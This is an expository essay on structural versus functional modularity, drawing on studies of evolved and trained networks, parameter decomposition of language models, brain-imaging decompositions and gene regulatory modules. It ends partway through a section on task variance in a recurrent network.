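In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon gave an influential explanation of why networks become modular, which is that varied demands produce modules. They evolved tiny networks on a computer by repeatedly copying the more successful ones with random changes. Each network received a picture four pixels wide and two pixels high, and had to detect whether there was a certain kind of pattern on the left and another on the right. When this goal stayed fixed, the networks that evolved were not modular.

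Kashtan and Alon then alternated the goal between "left and right" and "left or right". Both goals require the network to recognise the same patterns on each side and differ only in how it should combine the answers. This time the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs. When the goal changed, only the final part had to change.

This finding may not be very robust. In a later informal attempt to repeat the experiment, with a simpler rule for choosing which networks to copy, the networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules on the same picture task with a fixed goal by penalizing connections. Their modular networks then adapted faster when the goal changed. Perhaps a penalty on connections creates modules, and changing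 goals make them useful.

Filan and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary training. They trained some networks to take a picture of two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. Other networks received two examples of the same digit and had to name it. Adding should favour processing the two halves of the picture separately. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained to add did divide more cleanly than the others, but their n-cuts themselves were no lower.

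### Separate wiring without separate functions

In these experiments the structure emerged from training or evolution. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, instead fixed the structure and measured which functions developed in it. They built a network from two sub-networks and gave each one a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network can recognise its own digit and needs information from its partner only about whether the other digit is odd or even.

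Each sub-network had 100 neurons with all 10,000 possible connections among them, counting each direction separately. A fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections led from each sub-network to the other. For every connection inside a sub-network there were thus p connections between them, which puts a share 1/(1 + p) of all connections inside. Chance would put half of them there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

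Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the sub-networks disappear. It is 0.41 with 1,000 connections in each direction and 0.49 with 100.

Researchers have no agreed measure of specialisation, so Béna and Goodman used three:

- **Bottleneck:** They passed each sub-network's output through only five neurons, then retrained the connections after these neurons to name one digit or the other. A specialised sub-network should allow accurate naming of its own digit but not of its partner's.
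- **Weight mask:** They froze the trained weights, searched for the 5% of them that could best name one digit, and counted how many of these lay in each sub-network.
- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a sub-network's activity remained.

They converted each measure to a score by subtracting the value for the other digit from the value for the sub-network's own digit, then dividing by the sum of the two. For example, if retraining gave 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on the other, the score would be 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. A sub-network that handles both digits equally well scores 0.

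On all three measures, networks with a Q of 0.35 could show little or no specialisation. For comparison, the six-node graph, with its two obvious groups, has a Q of 0.357. On the bottleneck and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The weight-mask score rose earlier but remained low until Q was about 0.4.

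Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with smaller sub-networks and revised measures. One new measure was to remove a sub-network's activity and see which digit was then recognised less accurately. They again found only weak specialisation even with Q above 0.4. Sub-networks specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then helped to predict the other. They specialised more when they had fewer neurons or when there were fewer connections between the sub-networks. When both sub-networks received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, because a sub-network too small to recognise both digits had to rely on the other sub-network for one of them.

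Specialisation also changed during a trial. When only one digit had appeared, both sub-networks began to specialise in it. Once both digits were present, each sub-network specialised in its own digit. This specialisation then faded as the sub-networks exchanged information, and it faded faster in densely interconnected networks. A label such as "the part that recognises the left digit" could therefore be accurate early in a trial but not a moment later.

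These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer roles from the wiring diagram of a brain. In Béna and Goodman's networks, two equally large groups of neurons with a tenth as many connections between them as within them (a Q of about 0.41) are usually both involved in both tasks. Anatomists who found the same arrangement in a brain therefore couldn't assume that each group had a separate function. Heavily intermixed connections don't rule out specialised parts either, since a function could depend on neurons scattered across several clusters.

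A wiring diagram can still rule out functional labels. If no path connects a group of neurons to the eyes, the group cannot be responding to light on the retina, however densely its members are connected. Where a group's inputs come from may also be a better guide to its role than how densely it is connected, because Béna and Goodman's sub-networks specialised more when each received only its own digit.

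Their networks were very small, and the task required the sub-networks to exchange only one bit. They acknowledge that a task requiring more communication might shift the level of Q at which specialisation appears, and that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But one clear case is enough to show that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity, and they designed this one to make specialisation easy.

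Training networks to be modular has produced similar evidence. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, describe earlier work in which a training penalty pushed connections into predefined groups. The groups became structurally modular but did not reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks. Rossigneux and Haroun instead made the groups compete, without constraining the connections, so that only the most active group in a layer stayed on for each picture. An extra term in the training objective kept all the groups in use. On photographs from 100 classes, classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. These modules are groups of neurons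 that the network uses together, whether or not they are densely connected.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Turning a network into a graph discards much of the information in its weights. For example, Filan and colleagues used the weights' absolute values, so two strong connections look important even if their effects always cancel out. Parameter decomposition instead splits the actual weights into a sum of simpler sets of weights, called parameter components.

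We can write the same weights as a sum in many ways. Suppose a layer turns the inputs x and y into the outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. We can reproduce this layer exactly with either of two pairs of components. The first pair has one component for each input, so that one adds 2x to the first output and x to the second, and the other adds y and 2y. In the second pair, one component computes x + y and adds 1.5 times this sum to both outputs, while the other computes x − y, adds half of it to the first output and subtracts half from the second.

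The data can help us choose how to divide the layer. Suppose that x and y are always either equal or exact opposites. The component that reads their difference contributes nothing when they are equal, and the one that reads their sum contributes nothing when they are opposites. So we need only one component at a time if we divide the layer by sum and difference, but we always need both if we divide it by input. Each of these components is a rank-one matrix, which reads along one direction in activation space and writes along one direction.

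*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with the network needing as few of them as possible on any one input. Braun and colleagues had pursued the same aims earlier in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their method estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, then runs the network with only the sum of the most important ones. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the same output as the original, and penalises complicated components. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of computation.

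The stochastic method uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices instead. A second network predicts how important each piece is on the current input, with a value g between 0 and 1. The method then replaces the original matrix W with

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + …,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the pieces and each m is a random number between that piece's g and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 may have any strength from zero to full. Training tries to make as many g values as possible small without letting these random changes alter the output.

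Researchers first tried these methods on toy models, small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Some of these networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so the correct answer was one component per feature rather than one per neuron. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the methods can recover such mechanisms, including ones that do not line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. Before that paper, researchers had also used the approach to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy task, but for natural language they had applied the stochastic method only to a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

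Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition. It chooses the strengths of unimportant pieces at random, but also searches for the combination of strengths that distorts the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that distortion. Another penalty discourages pieces that matter on many inputs, because such a piece may combine several unrelated mechanisms.

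They explain the need for the stricter test with a spurious decomposition. It has a separate component for every text in the training data, which reproduces the network's output on that text and is declared important only there. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. The network then needs only one component per text, but the decomposition is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails the stricter test, which requires that we can remove the unimportant components in any combination, because leaving some of the other texts' components on would spoil the output.

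The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. The number in use barely changed when the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original. This partly answers the worry that the number of components found depends on the experimenter's choices, as it does with sparse autoencoders.

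The pieces also span multiple attention heads. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous word fragment, or token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of pieces spread over several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent positions, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. The label "previous-token head" is too narrow for this network because the head is only part of the mechanism.

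Bushnaq and colleagues, however, labelled the pieces by examining the texts on which they were active or important, rather than the weights. They found one piece for punctuation and other separators, for example, and another for words like "and" and "but". The division into pieces also depends on running the network on data, since the importance values measure effects on its output. Parameter decomposition therefore uses much more than a wiring diagram, and no comparable method could recover similar pieces from a brain's anatomy alone.

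The decomposition is also only approximate. With all its pieces at full strength, it predicts text almost as well as the original model, with an error of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the important pieces, the error is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. Pieces classed as unimportant can have a large effect in combination. The most damaging combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but the one found by a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that perfect robustness is desirable, since a thorough search can exploit meaningless noise, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

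They also have no principled measure of how simple a piece is, and they have not yet explained how pieces interact when they contribute to the same neuron. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, for instance, one piece might contribute 2 to a neuron and another −3. The first would activate the neuron on its own, but together they leave it at zero. Knowing what each piece reads and writes is therefore not enough to work out what the network computes.

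## Evidence from responses in brains and cells

Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. To find out what the parts of a brain or cell do, researchers also need to record how those parts respond under different conditions.

### What neuroscientists mean by a module

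Neuroscientists use the word "module" in at least three senses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), meant a mental mechanism that handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and cannot use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them, because the mechanism that estimates length cannot use that knowledge.

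Other neuroscientists, such as Nancy Kanwisher, are more interested in specialised regions, patches of the brain that respond much more strongly to one kind of thing than to others. These regions don't have to be closed in Fodor's sense. For example, a face area would still be specialised for faces even if its response depended on whether the person was paying attention.

Olaf Sporns and others who study the brain as a graph use "module" to mean a community, a densely linked cluster of regions that they find with scores such as Q. The links may be nerve fibres or correlations between regions' activity over time. A community could easily contain regions with different specialities, and a module in Fodor's sense could be spread over several communities.

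Brain regions are also in roughly the same place from person to person. If a patch in the same place responds to faces in most people, the response is unlikely to be a fluke of one scan. Researchers can't use position this way in artificial networks, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Neuron 37 in one trained network therefore has no special relation to neuron 37 in another.

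### Localisers

A localiser is a short experiment that compares a few chosen conditions to find a region in each person's brain. To find the fusiform face area, for example, researchers show someone faces and other objects, then mark which voxels in that part of the brain respond more to the faces. They then measure how the marked voxels respond to other things, such as houses or hands. Because they locate the region separately in each person, the method still works if the region's position varies a little between people.

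The second measurement has to use new data. Suppose that 10,000 voxels respond equally to faces and objects, and that noise alone passes the researchers' threshold one time in a thousand. About ten voxels will then look selective for faces. They will show a clear preference for faces in the data used to choose them, but not in a new scan.

A localiser is easy to run and answers a specific question clearly, but it can only find what researchers thought to look for. It also doesn't show whether the chosen comparison captures what the region mainly responds to. A face area, for example, might respond to roundness or to anything the person finds interesting.

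### Sorting 165 sounds

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) tried to avoid this limitation, which they thought affected many brain-imaging studies, including their own. In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, they measured responses to many sounds, used an algorithm to divide the table of responses into parts, and only then looked for labels for those parts.

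The researchers started with 280 everyday sounds, each two seconds long, and dropped those that people in an online test often failed to recognise. From the rest they kept the 160 that people rated most common, such as a flushing toilet, a barking dog and a pop song. They added five clips of foreign speech to separate the sound of speech from its meaning. Ten people listened to the sounds in a scanner and pressed a button whenever a sound was quieter than the others in its group, a task that encouraged them to attend equally to all the sounds. The result was a table with 165 rows, one per sound, and 11,065 columns, one per voxel.

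A voxel may contain several populations of neurons, so its response can be a misleading mixture. An invented example shows how:

| Sound | Pitch neurons | Music neurons | Voxel with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin tune | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person speaking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hammering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The music neurons in this voxel do not respond to speech. But the voxel as a whole responds half as strongly to speech as to the violin, so a researcher who looked only at voxels would conclude that it was mildly selective for music.

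Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore approximated the table of responses, D, as a product of two smaller tables:

D ≈ RW.

R lists how strongly each component responds to each sound, and W lists how much each component contributes to each voxel. With six components, R and W together hold about 67,000 numbers, compared with 1.8 million in D.

However, many pairs of tables fit D equally well. Suppose a voxel contains an amount p of the pitch neurons and an amount m of the music neurons. It then responds to speech with strength p and to the violin with strength p + m. An amount p of "speech-only neurons" and an amount p + m of "violin-only neurons" would give the same responses, so no measurement of these three sounds could rule out that description.

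To choose between such descriptions, the researchers relied on the fact that the sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. The true components should therefore be the ones whose amounts, across all the voxels, are distributed least like a bell curve. In the example, p + m is a sum, which counts against the description with "violin-only neurons".

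This criterion would fail if the true amounts followed a bell curve. But the amounts of all six components were lopsided, with most of each component concentrated in a few voxels. We would expect this if neurons with similar responses sit close together. A second algorithm with different assumptions about the amounts found very similar components.

The researchers had to choose the number of components. Six explained more than 80% of the variation that was repeatable from scan to scan, and adding more made predictions for new data worse. They warn that the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, may have more than six kinds of response. The number of components also depends on how finely the scanner can resolve the brain, how noisy the scans are, and how much the chosen sounds differ.

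### How the music component got its name

The algorithm had no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels were. To interpret the sixth component, the researchers ranked the sounds by how strongly the component responded to them and compared the ranking with categories that people had assigned to the sounds online. People had classed 28 of the top 30 sounds as music. The other two, wind chimes and a ringtone, are also melodic. The component responded only weakly to speech, even though speech has pitch.

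The fifth component responded most to speech. All the listeners were native English speakers, but the component responded at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, so "speech" is a better label than "language" or "meaning". The other four components responded to low frequencies, high frequencies, rapid changes in sound, and pitch.

The researchers checked whether "music" was standing in for some simpler property of the sounds, using standard measures of each sound's frequencies and how they vary. These measures explained between 67% and 86% of the variation in each of the first four components. For the speech and music components, the categories explained more than 80%, and the acoustic measures added little. This rules out the simpler properties that the researchers measured, though "music" could still be standing in for one that nobody has thought of measuring.

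The researchers also used the labels to predict that if the sixth component responds to musical structure, it should respond less when that structure is missing. They cut music and speech into 30-millisecond pieces, rearranged them, and played the results to eight of the original listeners. They used the table W from the first experiment to work out how each component responded to the new sounds. The music component responded less to scrambled music than to intact music, and the speech component responded less to scrambled speech. The responses of the other four components hardly changed. A later study, *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, reused the six components in a similar way to compare natural sounds with synthetic ones.

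Individual voxels gave much weaker evidence of selectivity for music. In the tenth of voxels that most clearly contained the music component, it accounted for only 49% of the total weight, and the pitch component accounted for another 20%. The speech component accounted for 70% of the weight in the equivalent group of voxels. This may be why earlier studies had rarely found a strong preference for music. The evidence for a separate population of music neurons therefore came from separating the responses statistically rather than from observing such a population directly.

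Later work mostly supports the separation. *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training* (Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues, 2021) used 192 sounds and found a very similar component in ten people with almost no musical training. *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) used electrodes inside the skull, which measure neural activity more directly than a scanner does. It again found distinct responses to speech and to music. It also found a population that the six components had not separated, which responded to singing but not to instrumental music or speech.

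However, *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, which used electrode recordings from 18 patients, reported mostly shared responses. In one region-level analysis, most regions responded to both speech and music in every patient. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because the analysis also classed a patient's region as "shared" if some of its electrodes responded only to speech and others only to music. Two separate populations in the same region would therefore have counted as shared.

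### Drawing borders in the cerebellum

Researchers can use the same kind of table to divide the brain into regions. They have long associated the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with movement, but it is also active in many mental tasks. Its tissue looks much the same throughout, so anatomists usually divide it by its folds into ten lobules. King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, asked whether these lobules match differences in function.

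The researchers scanned 24 people for about five and a half hours each. The 26 tasks, which included tapping finger sequences, remembering recent items, watching films and resting, provided 47 conditions. The researchers factored the table of conditions and voxels, much as in the study of sounds. They then assigned each voxel to the component with the highest weight there, rather than treating it as a mixture, and this produced a map of ten regions.

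An algorithm like this will always draw borders, so King and colleagues tested whether the borders were real. Neighbouring voxels tend to respond alike wherever the borders lie, so the researchers compared pairs of voxels that were the same distance apart, some within one region and some on opposite sides of a border. If the border is real, the pairs within a region should have more similar response profiles. The average correlation was only slightly higher for pairs within a lobule (0.28) than for pairs in different lobules (0.25). At one well-known fold, between the lobules called Crus I and Crus II, the two kinds of pairs did not differ.

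The difference for the new ten-region map was 0.159, but this figure comes from the same tasks that the researchers had used to draw the map. To test the approach on other tasks, they used the two sets of 17 into which they had divided the tasks, with eight tasks in both. They drew a map from each set and tested it on the tasks that appeared only in the other. The average difference was only slightly smaller, at 0.130, which is good evidence that the borders reflect something more general than the particular tasks.

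This is weaker evidence that the cerebellum has exactly ten regions. A map with 17 regions scored 0.133 on new tasks, which was not reliably different from the ten-region map's score, and one with seven scored 0.121. King and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum can be divided in several equivalent ways, and they chose ten regions for practical reasons.

Position was also a less reliable guide than one might expect. People shared only 28% of the repeatable variation in activity patterns, and the shared part consisted of broad patterns more than five millimetres across. The finer detail differed from person to person. A map based on one person's own scans predicted that person's borders for new tasks better than the group map did.

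The researchers labelled the regions last. *Population-wide cerebellar growth models of children and adolescents*, a later study that used the map, lists the labels as left-hand presses, right-hand presses, eye movements, action observation, divided attention (once for each side), narrative, word comprehension, verbal fluency and autobiographical recall. Each label names the features that best described the tasks to which the region responded, so the labels depend on which tasks the researchers included. For example, they could not have labelled any region "foot movements", whatever it does, because none of the tasks involved moving the feet. The responses were also unreliable in the lobules that other studies have linked to foot movements.

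Other researchers had already divided the cerebellum into communities, using correlations in activity while people rested. King and colleagues compared these maps with their own task-based maps on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match. On average, the resting maps scored 0.33 against each other and the task-based maps scored 0.47, but resting maps scored only 0.15 against task-based ones. A community in the graph sense is therefore a poor substitute for a region defined by its responses to tasks.

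### Reasoning backwards from a label

Once a region has a label, researchers often use that label to interpret new experiments. In early studies, the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, became active when people had to deal with conflicting information, such as the word RED printed in green ink. In many later papers, researchers took activity there as a sign that a task involved conflict. But *When fixing problems kills personal development* points out that physical or mental effort activates the region even without conflict. According to *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, gaining or losing a reward also activates it.

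Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from brain activity. Russell Poldrack wrote an influential critique of it in 2006. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer on another way to measure brain activity, contrasts reverse inference with forward inference, which goes from a task to the brain activity it produces. Even when a forward inference is entirely reliable, the corresponding reverse inference can be almost worthless.

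Bayes' rule explains why. It gives the probability that a task involves conflict, given that a region is active:

P(conflict | active) = P(active | conflict) × P(conflict) / P(active).

The denominator, P(active), covers every kind of task that activates the region. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 tasks involve conflict. Here are three imaginary regions:

| Region | Active when there is conflict | Active when there is none | Probability of conflict if the region is active |
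|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 1% | 88% |

Region A is active in 16 of the 20 tasks with conflict, but also in 48 of the 80 without it. Seeing it active therefore raises the probability of conflict only from 20% to 25% (16 of 64 activations). Region B responds to conflict as often as region A, so an experiment that tested only tasks with conflict could not tell them apart. Region C is inactive in most tasks with conflict, but its activity is the best evidence of conflict among the three because almost nothing else activates it.

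The result also depends on how common conflict was among the tasks. If half of all tasks involved it, activity in region A would raise the probability from 50% to 57%. The scan would add only 7 percentage points, and the rest would come from the starting assumption.

This problem still affects debates about moral judgement. One influential theory holds that quick emotional responses compete with slower reasoning, and part of the evidence comes from brain scans of people considering moral dilemmas. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the theory, objects that this evidence relies on reverse inference. If the active regions are not specific to emotion or to reasoning, their activity cannot show which of the two produced a judgement. The critique cites the philosopher Colin Klein, who called such scans "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

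### Large databases and response profiles

Some researchers concluded from Poldrack's critique that all reverse inferences are invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* considers this too pessimistic, which seems right, since region B in the table would support a good reverse inference. The difficulty is finding out how often a region is active when the process of interest is absent, which no single experiment with a few conditions can establish.

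Large databases can help researchers estimate how strongly activity in a brain area indicates a particular mental process. NeuroSynth collects the locations of brain activity reported in thousands of published papers, along with the words those papers use. Researchers can then calculate how much more often papers mention "conflict" when they report activity in a particular place. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* credits an analysis in NeuroSynth with a central insight: some brain structures are active in so many tasks that their activity is weak evidence of what a person is doing. Researchers can take this into account by combining studies.

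A database of papers contains the assumptions of the people who wrote them. If many researchers describe their tasks as involving conflict because the anterior cingulate was active, the database will confirm the link. *A Functional Atlas of the Cerebellum Based on NeuroSynth Task Coordinates* acknowledges that the terms reflect researchers' current consensus about mental processes. How often a term appears also reflects how often researchers choose to study a process, which may differ a lot from how often people use it.

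Testing many tasks in the same people avoids some of these problems. In a database, a difference between two tasks may come from a difference between the people who performed them. King and colleagues could compare any two tasks in their battery directly because all the tasks shared a common baseline. But the battery's 47 conditions are still very few compared with everything a person can do.

Michael Anderson and Luiz Pessoa draw the more radical conclusion that most brain regions contribute to many kinds of task. They think researchers should describe a region by a profile of how strongly it takes part in each kind, instead of giving it a single label. Region A's profile might include conflict, effort and reward, which would at least discourage the reverse inference from its activity to conflict. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* comes a little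 closer to such a profile by using the label "multi-demand" for regions that were active in several kinds of executive control, such as switching between tasks and suppressing a response.

A profile of the tasks that activate a region is less misleading than a label based on only one of them, but a region active in many tasks does not necessarily have many roles. It might carry out one operation that all the tasks require, such as estimating how much effort something is worth. The profile would then list when the region is useful without identifying what it does. To find the shared operation, researchers would need conditions that vary it within each task.

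### Genes that rise and fall together

Biologists use similar methods to group genes. They grow cells under many conditions, measure the expression of every gene, and look for genes whose expression rises and falls together. Such genes often share a regulator, typically a protein that binds to DNA near them and raises or lowers their expression. Researchers can also compare the same gene across experiments because, unlike a unit in an artificial network, a gene keeps its identity from one cell to another.

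In *Module networks*, Segal, Shapira and colleagues (2003) grouped yeast genes into 50 modules and used expression data to predict which regulators controlled each one. The method produces testable hypotheses of the form "regulator X regulates module Y under conditions W". These hypotheses are more precise than most labels for brain regions because they include a cause and the conditions under which it applies.

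Thirty of the 50 modules contained genes that the predicted regulator was already known to control. This test is fairly lenient, since a module can pass even if some of its genes are not known targets. In 15 modules, the researchers matched a predicted regulator to the DNA sequence it is known to bind. Their new experiments also supported three predictions about proteins whose roles were previously unknown.

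However, expression data can miss some regulators. A cell may contain a steady amount of a regulator that becomes active only when a nutrient binds to it. The expression of the regulator's gene would then not show when the regulator was active.

Sastry, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*, found modules without using the regulators' expression as a guide. They collected 278 *E. coli* expression profiles covering 154 conditions, all from one laboratory with one standard protocol. They analyzed the profiles with independent component analysis, which belongs to the same family of methods as the algorithm used for the 165 sounds. They compare the problem to a room where three people are talking and three microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. The algorithm recovers the separate voices by finding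 signals that are as statistically independent as possible. In the cell, each expression profile corresponds to a microphone and each regulator to a voice.

The method gives each component a fixed list of genes, each weighted by how strongly the component affects it, and an activity level for each condition. A gene can belong to several components. Freyre-González, Alonso-Pavón and colleagues (2008), in *Functional architecture of Escherichia coli*, had earlier divided the bacterium's regulatory network into independent modules and likewise found that some genes combine the responses of more than one module.

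Sastry and colleagues found 92 components, which together accounted for 68% of the variation in expression. They compared the genes in each component with a database of more than 7,000 known regulatory interactions. Sixty-one components overlapped significantly with the targets of known regulators. Another 15 reflected genetic differences between the bacteria, such as deleted genes, 10 contained genes with a common biological function, and the remaining six were unexplained.

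On average, 78% of the genes in the 61 regulated modules were known targets of the matching regulator. The other genes could have been mistakes or undiscovered targets. The researchers checked two of the regulators, MetJ and CysB, by looking for the sites where they bind to DNA. They found MetJ sites near all 17 genes in its module, and CysB sites near all but one of the genes in its two modules. The modules were therefore more complete than the database, at least for these two regulators.

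They also tried to activate the modules on purpose by growing the bacteria in ten new nutrient mixtures. They expected the mixtures to activate 20 regulators, and 15 responded as predicted. Most of the mixtures were meant to activate two regulators at once. In two of these cases, the algorithm merged the two regulators into a single component, just as an engineer who recorded only cold, dark nights and warm, bright days could not separate the effects of cold from those of darkness.

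The activity of only 26 of the 61 regulated modules closely followed the expression of their regulator. For the others, a method that relied on the regulator's expression could easily have missed the connection or chosen the wrong regulator.

Overlap with known targets can also produce a misleading name. Two modules overlapped with the targets of a regulator called PurR, so Sastry and colleagues named them PurR-1 and PurR-2. The first mostly contains genes that handle purines, one of the two families of building blocks for DNA, and its activity closely followed the expression of PurR's gene. The second mostly contains genes for making pyrimidines, the other family, and its activity barely changed when PurR was missing. The researchers think a different mechanism probably controls the second module, although someone who read only its name would assume that PurR does.

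### The modules change with the data

Adding data can change which modules researchers find. When Sastry and colleagues increased their collection from 198 profiles to 278, 65 of the original 73 modules remained and 26 new ones appeared. Researchers can detect a module only if some condition activates it separately from the rest.

In *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* (2026), Bajpe, Shin and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the choice of samples. An earlier collection from the same laboratory held 1,035 samples, most from bacteria that had been genetically altered or had evolved in the laboratory. The team kept 150 samples of the unaltered strain and added 434 new ones. They found 115 modules, of which 77 matched known regulators. Only 61 of the 115 (53%) had a counterpart in the earlier collection, even though the two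 collections shared 150 samples.

Some of this difference is harmless, because 23 of the 115 modules contained a single dominant gene and probably represented noise. But the matching modules also changed. In one module, whose genes help the cell use certain acids made from sugars, nine genes appear in both versions, and the earlier version has five more. Bajpe and colleagues traced the additional genes to bacteria that had evolved to live on an unfamiliar nutrient and expressed all of these genes strongly. The algorithm grouped the genes correctly for the data it had, but the grouping reflected a mixture of strains rather than the ordinary bacterium.

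The modules also include only about 32% of the genes. The activity of the others varied less across the conditions, so the researchers had little evidence for grouping them. As with foot movements in the cerebellum, a gene that responds only to an untested condition will appear to do nothing.

### Guilt by association

If an uncharacterised gene has the same response profile as genes for making purines, a biologist may guess that it also has something to do with purines. Biologists call this guilt by association. Sastry and colleagues used their modules this way to suggest roles for 224 poorly understood genes. One prediction concerned *yjiY*, which other researchers independently confirmed to be a gene for transporting pyruvate into the cell.

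Genes can also vary together without doing the same job. Fast-growing bacteria make more of the machinery that builds proteins and express fewer of the genes that protect them from stress. Sastry and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between the activities of these two groups of genes. The activity of one group therefore helps to predict the activity of the other, but only because the cell has to divide its resources between growth and protection.

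Jesse Gillis and Paul Pavlidis raised a more general objection in papers from 2011 and 2012. Biologists often test guilt by association by hiding some known gene functions and checking whether an algorithm can recover them from the genes' associations. Gillis and Pavlidis argued that an algorithm can do well on this test just by favouring genes that have many known functions, because such a gene is a good guess for any function.

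Suppose there are 1,000 genes and 100 functions, with 50 genes involved in each function. A gene chosen at random then has a 5% chance of being involved in a given function. Suppose also that 100 of the genes are involved in 30 functions each. If an algorithm predicts these 100 genes for every function, an average of 30% of its predictions will be correct, six times the rate expected by chance. It will also find 30 of the 50 genes for the average function. But it predicts the same genes for making purines as for repairing DNA, so it has learned nothing about how the two functions differ. A brain region that is active in most tasks causes the same problem for reverse inference.

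They also found that a very small number of associations could account for most of a gene network's success on such tests. A good average score is therefore little evidence that a particular association is informative. This matters to a biologist who wants to label one gene, because the label depends on that gene's own associations.

Sastry and colleagues' strongest evidence is less vulnerable to this objection. They tested particular regulators by searching for binding sites and experimenting with new nutrients, and an algorithm that gave the same answer to every question would have failed these tests. Their suggestions for the poorly understood genes are more vulnerable. For example, they propose that *ydhC* makes a pump that removes purines from the cell, because its expression falls when the genes for making purines become more active and its sequence resembles that of a transporter.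 This is a sensible guess, but the evidence for it will remain indirect until someone measures what the pump carries.

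## Evidence from responses in trained networks

Neuroscientists have mostly trained laboratory animals on one task at a time, so they rarely know whether a neuron that is active in one task is also active in others. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) avoided this limitation by training an artificial network on 20 tasks and recording the activity of every unit in each task. They based most of the tasks on animal experiments. The tasks included pointing towards a stimulus or directly away from it, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, remembering a direction during a delay, and deciding whether two stimuli matched.

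The network was recurrent, meaning its 256 units fed their activity back to one another, so it could hold information after a stimulus disappeared. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

### Task variance

The researchers needed a measure of how much a unit takes part in a task that would work for all 20 tasks. They presented many different stimuli with the network's internal noise switched off. At each moment of the task they calculated how much the unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another, then averaged over time. This is the unit's task variance, TV. To compare two tasks, A and B, they calculated a fractional score:

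(TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B).

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, and one that varies only in task B scores −1. Here are two invented units, each with two stimuli and a single moment in time:

| | Activity in task A (left, right) | Activity in task B (left, right) | TV_A | TV_B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

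In task A, for example, unit 1's activity averages 0.5 and each reading differs from that average by 0.3, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09.

Unit 1's activity changes only three times as much in task A (0.6) as in task B (0.2). The score exaggerates this difference because variance uses squares, which makes the unit look almost entirely devoted to task A. Unit 2 takes part equally in both tasks, though its score would also be 0 if it responded more strongly to the left in one task and to the right in the other.

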